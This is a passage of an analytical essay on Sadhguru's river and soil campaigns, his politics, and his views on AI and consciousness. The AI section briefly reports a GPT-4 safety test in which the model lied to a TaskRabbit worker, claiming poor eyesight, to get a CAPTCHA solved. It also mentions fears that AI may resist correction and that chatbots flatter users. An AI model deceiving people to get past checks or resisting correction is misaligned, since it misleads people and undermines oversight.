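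Supporters say, with some justification, that a scheme that pays farmers is more likely to last than one that relies on goodwill. How much farmers gain is less certain. The annual report cites research suggesting that incomes can rise up to 6.4 times within 20 years. In November 2026 Sadhguru claimed increases of 300 to 800 percent in six to eight years, according to Free Press Journal's *Sadhguru Proposes “Tree-based Agriculture” For Maharashtra's Water Crisis* (2026). Valluvan, a farmer who spoke at the foundation's press conference in May, said his income had grown sixfold.

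Successful farmers are poor evidence when the organiser picks them. A proper test would follow everyone who planted in a given year, including those whose saplings died, and compare them with neighbours who kept their old crops. It would also separate large farms from small ones, because timber suits people who can afford to wait for it. Among the farmers who joined in 2024–25, the 380 with more than 25 acres together owned almost twice as much land as the 10,372 with 2.5 acres or less.

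### Whether trees bring back a river

In September 2019 the Coalition for Environmental Justice in India wrote to the actor Leonardo DiCaprio, asking him to withdraw his support for Cauvery Calling. About 90 groups and activists backed the letter, according to DW's *DiCaprio urged to cut support for India river project* (2019). They argued that the campaign favoured monoculture, and that planting on grasslands and floodplains could dry up streams and destroy wildlife habitat. The foundation replied that its draft policy warned against monoculture, as The Quint's *Sadhguru Sets Off on Bike* reports. DiCaprio did not withdraw his support.

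The foundation is more convincing on these points. Its nurseries offer 54 varieties, and the project's director, Anand Ethirajalu, says that all the planting is on private farmland. The letter's underlying concern about water is harder to answer. Trees usually move more water from the ground into the air than crops or grass do, and hydrologists have often found that planting trees in a catchment reduces the yearly flow of its streams. But on badly compacted soil, tree roots can help more rain sink in, which may keep a stream running longer into the dry season. The effect depends on the soil, species and spacing, so it has to be measured.

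In its annual report, the foundation projects that the trees will "intercept" 768 billion litres of rain a year, and counts this as a gain in water security. Spread over 85,000 hectares, that is about 90 centimetres of rain, nearly all that Tamil Nadu gets in an average year. Hydrologists use "interception" for rain caught by leaves, much of which evaporates without reaching the ground. If the foundation uses the word in this sense, it has counted a loss of water as a gain.

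In November 2026 the Cauvery was severely depleted at Mayiladuthurai, near its mouth, and the activist Appar Sundaram blamed low water at the Mettur Dam upstream (Deccan Chronicle's *Dry Cauvery Prompts Urgent Call for Mettur Water Release* (2026)). The shortage shows how much the flow in the delta depends on the dam. One dry spell does not show that the planting has failed, and a twentieth of the promised trees should not be expected to revive a river.

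Critics have also questioned the campaign's finances. Leo Saldanha, an Indian environmentalist, reviewed the accounts of Isha Outreach, the affiliate that runs the campaign. He told DW's *India* (2022) that it "spent nothing at all on planting trees" from the millions raised abroad. The foundation replied that its volunteers had planted millions of trees in two years. Both statements could be true, since other funds may have paid for the planting. Accounts showing whether foreign donations were spent on saplings would settle the dispute. The Karnataka High Court had ordered the foundation in January 2020 to disclose how it was raising money for the campaign.

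### Save Soil

Sadhguru launched Save Soil in March 2022 to address a problem that few people dispute. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization warns that 90 percent of the world's topsoil is likely to be at risk by 2050. Sadhguru wants farmers to return organic matter to their fields and governments to pay incentives for it. He rode about 30,000 kilometres from London to southern India in 100 days, and discussed soil in interviews with Trevor Noah and Joe Rogan. The campaign aimed to reach 3.5 billion people, or 60 percent of the world's voters, though Landscape News' *Sadhguru speaks* gives the aim as four billion.

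The UN Convention to Combat Desertification became a partner in Sadhguru's soil campaign, the World Food Programme signed an agreement, and the World Health Organization backed a presentation in Geneva, according to *The movement gaining momentum* by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). The Isha Foundation is an IUCN member. These organisations know the subject, so their support is good evidence that soil loss is serious and that Sadhguru's general remedy is sensible. But most of that support came in the campaign's first months, so it cannot be evidence of results.

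Some of his figures were careless. In an interview with ThePrint, he reportedly said that 27 percent of species were going extinct every year, and attributed the figure to the Food and Agriculture Organization. At that rate, fewer than one species in twenty would be left after a decade. He or the reporter probably misstated a familiar estimate of 27,000 species a year.

Prakash Kashwan, who studies environmental governance, told DW that such campaigns help only if they are tied to institutions that hold governments and companies to account. He called the movement a "dangerous distraction" from the work of grassroots activists. The foundation answered that governments find it hard to change policy without public support, so raising awareness and working with officials go together. This is reasonable, but it implies that the campaign should be judged by its effect on policy, since reaching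 billions of people is only a means to that end.

By that test, Save Soil has a modest record. Modi spoke at its event in Delhi on 5 June 2022 and accepted a handbook of soil policies (Kumari, 2022, *World Has Been Introduced to The Strength of India's Soil*). Gujarat, Rajasthan and Barbados signed agreements. By March 2026 the foundation had held 532 training programmes in regenerative farming, which reached 40,311 farmers, and its technical videos had 296 million views. The foundation also reports that organic carbon on one farm rose from under 0.5 to 3.36. A survey of soil on a random sample of the trained farmers' land would be better evidence than the number of views.

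The clearest policy changes concern trees. Tamil Nadu eased its rules on farm-grown timber early in 2026, and India's agriculture minister renamed agroforestry "tree-based farming". The foundation hopes the new name will reassure farmers who fear forest law when they harvest. Both changes remove a real obstacle, though other people also had reasons to want them. Maharashtra has so far only promised changes. On 21 November its chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, said he would add tree planting on farms to the state's water programme and send a team to learn from the foundation.

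### The award and the statue

Fadnavis made that promise while presenting Sadhguru with the Global Peace Honours 2026. Sadhguru and his foundation have received many other awards, including a state environment award in 2012 and a National Water Award in 2018. The Padma Vibhushan is by far the most prestigious, and readers could easily mistake it for a reward for his work on rivers.

Sadhguru's Padma Vibhushan cannot be cited as a judgement on his plans for rivers or soil. The government announced the honour on 25 January 2017, as Rediff's *Sharad Pawar, Murli Manohar Joshi get Padma Vibhushan* (2017) reported the same day, and the president conferred it in April, before Rally for Rivers began on 3 September. The official notice from the President's Secretariat (2017) lists his field as "Spiritualism". Project GreenHands was old enough to have counted in his favour, and Sadhguru said that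 the award recognised the work of the foundation's seven million volunteers, according to Business Standard.

A month after the announcement, on 24 February 2017, Modi came to the Isha Yoga Center to unveil the Adiyogi, a bust of the god Shiva as the first yogi. It is 112 feet high, weighs about 500 tonnes and holds the Guinness record for the largest bust sculpture. Sadhguru designed it, and the foundation built it from 20,000 iron plates supplied by the state-owned Steel Authority of India. Modi praised yoga and called for the protection of nature (Firstpost's *Narendra Modi unveils 112-foot Shiva idol*). The centre's own effect on the forest was in dispute, and The Quint points out that some of the disputed buildings received retrospective approval soon after the visit. The timing is awkward for the foundation, but it does not prove that the visit led to the approval.

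### Parties and the citizenship law

Modi's involvement in the statue, the river policy and the soil campaign would be unremarkable for a prime minister if Sadhguru had kept out of politics. Sadhguru says he belongs to no camp. When the actor Ayushmann Khurrana asked him how to choose the right political stance, he replied that he subscribes to no party, that nobody else should, and that party membership "is becoming a tribe". He wants people to judge a government on its performance and vote accordingly. This fits his teaching that a person's sense of identity directs the intellect and can corrupt it.

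Others call him a Hindu nationalist, someone who believes that India is fundamentally a Hindu nation and that its politics should reflect this. Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) is the movement's main party. ThePrint's *Jaggi Vasudev is the Ducati-riding guru for the Modi Age* found a "remarkable congruence" between his statements and the party's agenda, even on the goods and services tax. The Swaddle's *Sadhguru on The Daily Show Signals the Spread of Soft Hindutva* describes a gentler version of the ideology that reaches Western audiences as spirituality. A critic told VICE World News that Sadhguru's role is to bring Hindu nationalism to a wider audience.

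The Citizenship (Amendment) Act of 2019 made it easier for Hindus, Sikhs, Buddhists, Jains, Christians and Parsis who had come from Afghanistan, Bangladesh and Pakistan to become citizens, but left out Muslims. Large protests followed. Sadhguru defended the law in a video, which Modi shared on 30 December as a "lucid explanation", according to Firstpost's *Narendra Modi tweets Jaggi Vasudev's 'lucid explanation' of CAA* (2019). Sadhguru criticised the government for communicating badly, but not for the law itself.

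In the same video Sadhguru, who tells people to judge governments on the facts, admitted he had not read the Act in full. He then scolded the protesting students for behaving "like illiterate people" who relied on WhatsApp rumours and could not "read the damn Act" (The News Minute's *Jaggi Vasudev chides students over not reading CAA*).

His support for the law is consistent with his claim to back no party, because people can agree with a government on a law without backing its party. It also does not prove that he is a Hindu nationalist, since the law covers Christians and one can favour it out of concern for persecuted minorities. But Ahmadis in Pakistan and Hazaras in Afghanistan are also persecuted, and the law excludes them because they are Muslims. Anyone who supports it on humanitarian grounds needs to explain why religion should decide who qualifies.

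He has made other remarks that lean the same way. In 2019 he called a Muslim student in London a "Taliban", and apologised after heavy criticism. In 2022 he told a state broadcaster that television exaggerated religious intolerance and that India had been free of major communal violence for a decade, VICE World News reported. But riots in Muzaffarnagar in 2013 killed about 60 people, and riots in Delhi in 2020 killed more than 50. Most of the dead in both places were Muslims. Judging by his public statements, it is fair to call him a reliable ally of Modi's government on questions that matter to Hindu nationalists. It is less clear whether he shares their whole idea of India, and his advice to give up party membership would be as unwelcome to the BJP as to any other party.

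## Artificial intelligence in his talks

Sadhguru gave governments draft policies on rivers and soil, but in his talks on artificial intelligence he mostly makes an argument about what people should do with themselves once machines can think. His forecasts about work have been fairly accurate, though he says much less about the dangers of AI.

One of Sadhguru's fullest statements of the argument is probably also one of the oldest. In *What Does Artificial Intelligence’s Growth Mean for Humanity?*, an undated article on Isha's website, he answers a questioner who mentions IBM, Google and university laboratories but no chatbot, so the exchange probably took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He replies that "any intelligence is good", that computers will soon think far better than people, and that in the end "only meditators will be employed". Isha also gives no date for his talk at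 the National Institute of Design in Ahmedabad on whether AI is a boon or a bane. His earliest remarks with a likely date are in *Sadhguru*, Paranjape's Gulf News column about a conversation at the ashram on 13 January. The year was evidently 2021, since Sadhguru had just crossed the United States by motorcycle during the pandemic.

Sadhguru spoke about AI more often after ChatGPT's release. According to Isha, he discussed it in April 2023 with Ananya Birla, a singer and company director, at an Economic Times event in New Delhi. In September 2024 he appeared twice at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. Isha's *Keep Up With Sadhguru* reports that he spoke with the head of the American Cancer Society on 17 September, and with the actor Matthew McConaughey and the primatologist Jane Goodall the next day. In February 2025 the YouTuber Khalid Al Ameri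 interviewed him in Dubai. In that interview, *Future of AI & Consciousness* (Sadhguru, 2025), he looked forward to machines freeing people from mechanical work.

That July he gave the Free Press Journal, a Mumbai newspaper, a long interview on technology, and in November he told business leaders that AI would do away with "intellectual coolies". He also spoke with AI leaders in Silicon Valley, probably in 2025 or 2026, since his description of the conversation promotes a meditation app he launched in 2025. They asked whether he feared AI, what children should now learn, and whether consciousness results from processing information. In April 2026, The Sadhguru Podcast released *Kailash, Movies & AI*, in which the film director Nag Ashwin asked him about AI and cinema.

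### From thinking to meditating

Sadhguru argues that thought is "fundamentally computing", since the mind takes in data and turns it into something sensible. He concludes that machines will come to do it better than people, and that jobs and schooling that depend on the intellect will lose their value. But he holds that thought and emotion have nothing to do with consciousness, which machines lack. He therefore says people should meditate to work on what no machine can match.

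He was right about what the machines would be able to do. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and doing software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This does not prove that human thought is computation, because a machine can reach the same answer in a different way, but that difference will not matter to an employer choosing between them. He was wrong, however, to contrast people, who make mistakes and "can always forge information", with a machine that is "clear cut", as he does on the Inner Engineering website. Chatbots also make mistakes, and they present invented facts and references in confident language.

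On the same website he predicts that education and professions as we know them will be "meaningless" within 10 to 15 years. This confuses what a skill earns with what it is worth to the person who has it. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still learn chess. Sadhguru took a degree in English literature and then went into poultry farming, so he should know that education can have uses other than employment. Education may also matter more as machines improve, because someone who never learned to reason can't tell when a machine's reasoning is wrong. He told Mastakar (2025), in *Sadhguru Shares How Technology Can Be A Tool For Deep Awareness*, that children would no longer need to "waste time" learning to add two and two.

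He also looks forward to machines doing "all the menial jobs". But his own premises imply that machines should first take over work that consists of handling data. That is roughly what has happened, since AI drafts contracts and writes programs, while few robots clean houses or pick fruit.

The difficulty is clearest in the November 2025 speech with which Sadhguru opened INSIGHT, the foundation's four-day course for business owners and senior executives, before more than 200 participants. Free Press Journal's *With AI, Power Of 'Intellectual Coolies' Is Going To Go Away* (2025) quotes him as "so happy" about the change. ("Coolie" is a colonial word for a hired labourer, and often an insult.) People fear that everything will go, he said, but "only data-related things will go away". If thought is computing with data, however, those things include most of the work of lawyers, accountants, engineers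 and researchers, and much of what executives do. He told the audience that entrepreneurs need not worry and that AI would open "a million new possibilities" for them, but nothing in his argument exempts business planning.

Sadhguru said AI would challenge people who thought one good job interview had settled their lives. In India, a salaried job is often a family's way out of poverty, so it is reasonable to want one.

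Elsewhere he takes the loss of work more seriously. In 2021 he told Paranjape that in 20 to 40 years large parts of humanity might not need to work, and that so much leisure would "drive people crazy". By July 2025 he was talking about a guaranteed income within 15 to 20 years. He thought that, as people are now, 40 percent could slide into idleness, overeating, drink and drugs, 20 to 30 percent could become arrogant and quarrelsome, and another 20 to 30 percent could do wonderful things. He gave no source for these figures. Trials of guaranteed income have mostly found small reductions in work, but participants could still look for jobs. Nobody has run a trial in a society without jobs, so his worry is reasonable even if the percentages are invented. Meditation might well help some people who become idle, but so might sport, gardening or looking after grandchildren.

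None of this supports his claim that "only meditators will be employed", which he may have meant as a joke. If a machine cannot do something, its owner will not necessarily pay a human to do it. Meditation mainly benefits the meditator. If it also makes someone calmer or kinder at work, an employer will pay for the calm or kindness and may accept a good imitation of it.

### The several meanings of intelligence

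Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "intelligence", which Sadhguru uses in at least two ways. In the early article it means the ability to work things out, and he welcomes artificial intelligence as much as any other kind. He imagines intelligent walls and pens and says that "without intelligence, there is no truth". He still used the word this way in July 2025, when he said that machines were smarter than us. But he also uses it to mean something more than memory or intellect. He had earlier told Paranjape that "memory is not intelligence", and on the Inner Engineering website he calls the intellect a small part of an intelligence that yoga divides into 16 parts.

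He reuses the example from his Google talk there, replacing the apple with a participant's lunch of instant noodles. This time he says that the intelligence that turns food into a body is in the gut, and that anyone who gained "conscious access" to it would "live magically" and stop worrying about AI.

Cows also turn food into their own bodies, so this ability is not unique to people. If intelligence means whatever keeps a body alive, people do have something that computers lack, but employers have never paid for it. Sadhguru would answer that the value lies in conscious access to this intelligence. He does not explain what a person with conscious access to digestion could do, so his promise is hard to test. The fear he is answering concerns intelligence in the ordinary sense, in which, by his own account, machines are outperforming people.

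Asia Times quotes him as predicting that "consciousness (chitta) will be valued over knowledge" in ten years. The word in brackets, which may be his or the magazine's, adds to the confusion because he uses chitta to mean the intelligence that builds the body. That intelligence digests food while a person thinks about something else, so it seems odd to equate it with consciousness.

### Whether machines lack consciousness

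Like Sadhguru, the British neuroscientist Anil Seth separates intelligence from consciousness. In Wharton's *Are We Building Sentient Machines?*, he says that intelligence is about doing and consciousness is about being and feeling. Seth thinks language models seem conscious because people readily attribute minds to anything that talks. He suspects that consciousness may depend on biology, in which case no program would be conscious, however intelligent. Functionalists instead think that consciousness comes from processing information in the right way, which would mean that a suitably organised computer could be conscious.

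Sadhguru concludes from the distinction between thinking and consciousness that machines have no consciousness, but this does not follow. If the two are different, a machine that thinks may or may not be conscious. Seth gives a reason to doubt that it would be, based on how living brains differ from computers. Sadhguru gives no reason in his early article, where he assumes what he needs to show by writing that a robot cannot meditate "because there is no consciousness".

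He might appeal to meditation. Experienced meditators often report that awareness continues when thoughts stop, which is some evidence that human consciousness is more than thinking. But meditators observe only their own minds, so they cannot learn through meditation whether a computer or a bat has any experience. Ackerman (2025), a computer scientist writing in Fortune, recommends admitting the uncertainty, which is the safer position while theories of consciousness conflict and there is no accepted test.

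He also says that emotions, like thoughts, "can be artificially created". Most people who ask whether AI is conscious want to know whether it can suffer. If a machine could feel real fear or distress, people might owe it some consideration even if it lacked consciousness in Sadhguru's special sense. His denial that machines can be conscious therefore leaves open the most pressing moral question about them, which is whether they can suffer.

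### "Pretty serious collateral damage"

Sadhguru's most direct warning about AI came at Dreamforce, in a session with Goodall and McConaughey. *From Treetops to AI*, Isha's edited text of the session, quotes him as saying the technology will move too fast for people to catch up, "so there will be pretty serious collateral damage". In the fuller transcript, *AI, Humanity*, the wording is "collateral and pretty serious", and he says the damage is unavoidable but can be reduced with compassion and an inclusive attitude. He compared humanity to an ant that has grown bigger than an elephant and can no longer walk wherever it likes without crushing things. Isha's edited text also changes the number of trees he mentioned from 112 million to 114 million, which was the target.

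His remedy was "individual human transformation". Without it, he said, "what we create will turn against us", because we do not know how to handle it. The day before, he had said that AI was incredible in the right hands and terrible in the wrong ones. In July 2025 he told Mastakar that we should "let technology grow unbridled" and train the hands that use it.

A tool's effects depend partly on its user, as Sadhguru argued and both Goodall and McConaughey agreed, but his plan does not fit the problem he described. If the danger is that AI moves faster than people can adapt, changing people one at a time is an unpromising response. Misuse depends on the worst users, so even if most people meditated, society would need some protection from the rest.

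AI could be dangerous even in good hands. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI fear that a system may acquire unintended aims through its training and resist correction, even if its makers are kind and careful. In the early article, Sadhguru treats unease about smarter machines as wounded pride, felt only by people who want to be the cleverest in the room. The Inner Engineering website introduces his remarks with the question of whether humans will "eventually lose control", but his answer is about schools and noodles rather than control.

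At Dreamforce, in the July interview and in the November speech, he proposed no law, regulator, safety test or limit on what companies may build, and he did not discuss whether AI could cause human extinction. The Silicon Valley conversation touched on policy, according to its description, which does not give his view. The title of one of his interviews includes "The Brink Of Extinction!" but does not mention AI, and he also uses "extinction" for the loss of soil.

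He told the Dreamforce audience that "you cannot stop a technology" because it expresses human aspirations. But governments have stopped or restricted several technologies, including ozone-destroying refrigerants. Sadhguru himself fears what a mercury ban would do to Siddha medicine, which makes sense only if some bans work. On soil, he asks governments for policies and incentives as well as a change of heart, and he has not explained why AI should need only a change of heart.

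### Two other Hindu teachers

Someone with a religious outlook can still call for AI regulation. Chinmay Pandya is pro vice-chancellor of Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalaya, a university in Haridwar belonging to the Hindu movement Gayatri Pariwar. At the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 16 February 2026, he cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI is an existential threat, and said that technology was advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. In The Tribune's *Final Invention?* (2026), he calls for laws, regulatory bodies that understand what they regulate, public education and cooperation across borders.

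Pandya gave two examples. In the first, a Belgian man killed himself in 2023 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot that had encouraged him, and Pandya asked who was accountable. In the second, an AI system asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out machines. When the worker asked if it was an AI, it replied that it was a person with poor eyesight. This happened in a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4, so nobody was harmed, but it shows that humans are not alone in forging information and that a system can lie without being conscious. Pandya called for laws but was vague about what they would contain, which is harder to work out. Still, he addressed the question of who should answer for the damage, which Sadhguru's appeal to compassion does not.

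Swami Sarvapriyananda is much closer to Sadhguru in philosophy. He leads the Vedanta Society of New York, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, invited him to discuss AI ethics in 2026. At the NDTV World Summit on 22 October, he used Vedanta's distinction between mind and consciousness to argue that an AI's skill at solving problems does not prove that it has experiences, according to EconoTimes' *Swami Sarvapriyananda Says AI Skills Do Not Prove Consciousness* (2026). In *Monk Explores AI's Potential, Warns Of Its Deeper Implications*, Mohan (2026) describes hearing him speak in November on the theme that AI is "intelligent but not conscious".

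Sadhguru could have said all of that, but Sarvapriyananda also said that "AI should be treated as a person", in IANS's *AI could be humanity’s 4th great ego shock* (2026), while adding that this did not imply consciousness in the human sense. The two statements are compatible. Companies are legal persons, and Indian courts have long treated temple deities as persons who can own property, without asking what they experience. It is less clear what treating AI as a person would require. It could mean ordinary courtesy or rights that an owner must respect, and rights would need a much better argument than courtesy.

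Sarvapriyananda asked Claude and ChatGPT why Anthropic's researchers favoured treating AI as human, and Hindustan Times took the headline of *We are machines, don't worry about how we feel* (2026) from Claude's answer. That answer is poor evidence of whether machines feel anything, since training shapes how a chatbot describes itself. Sadhguru and Sarvapriyananda both believe that machines lack consciousness, but evidently very little follows from this about how to treat them. Sadhguru concludes from it that people should meditate, while Sarvapriyananda can hold the same belief and still recommend that people treat the machine as a person.

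### Miracle of Mind and the imitations

Sadhguru's practical answer to the age of AI is Miracle of Mind, a free app that teaches a seven-minute meditation. In July 2025 he said he wanted three billion people to be using it daily within 18 to 24 months. He told Mastakar that studies at leading universities had shown seven minutes to be enough to raise the brain's alpha waves and steady a person's mood. He didn't name the studies, and an increase in alpha waves is weak evidence that a meditation works, because it happens in most people when they just close their eyes. The app also awards "streaks" for consistency, as phone games do, although in 2021 he had complained to Paranjape about people who tap at their phones through dinner.

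A feature called Ask Sadhguru uses AI and a database of his teachings to answer users' questions. Gulf News' *AI chatbots emerge as new-age gurus for spiritual seekers* (2026), an Associated Press report, places it among several such services, including Deepak Chopra's "Digital Deepak" and GitaGPT, in which avatars of the god Krishna give advice. A photograph in the report shows a lifelike Sadhguru chatbot in Los Angeles that August.

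Critics told the agency that chatbots lack a human guru's experience and can't be held accountable as a guru can. Researchers add that chatbots tend to agree with their users, while a teacher often has to disagree. Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, argued that sacred texts need a community to interpret them. The objection about experience is especially awkward for Sadhguru because he maintains, in PBD Podcast's *Who Is Sadhguru?*, that real knowledge comes from direct experience and not from second-hand ideas. A database of his sayings is second-hand, as are his books, but a chatbot also composes new advice in his name. If it follows his teachings faithfully, it would presumably also repeat his claims about mercury and eclipses.

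Supporters of these services reasonably reply that human gurus are scarce, expensive and sometimes unkind. Kripa Vaidyanathan, a yoga instructor in Chennai, took her sister to a well-known guru after the sister's daughter died in a car crash. He told the grieving mother that the death was the work of karma. The family found ChatGPT easier to talk to, though they have since found a guru they consider compassionate. This is only one family, but they used ChatGPT for the kind of help that Sadhguru expects people to keep getting from other humans.

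On 30 May 2025 the Delhi High Court granted Sadhguru an interim order against websites and unidentified people who were using AI to copy his face and voice without permission, often to sell things. The court relied on personality rights, which give people control over the commercial use of their name, likeness and voice, and ordered the fakes removed. In October it told Google to use its own technology against fraudulent advertisements on YouTube, including some that falsely showed him under arrest.

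Suing was sensible, and it is consistent with running his own chatbot, because he consented to that one. It is harder to reconcile with his telling Mastakar, eight weeks after the May order, that technology should grow unbridled. The forgers were a clear case of technology in the wrong hands, and he went to court to stop them. The court put legal duties on the companies that carried the forgeries.
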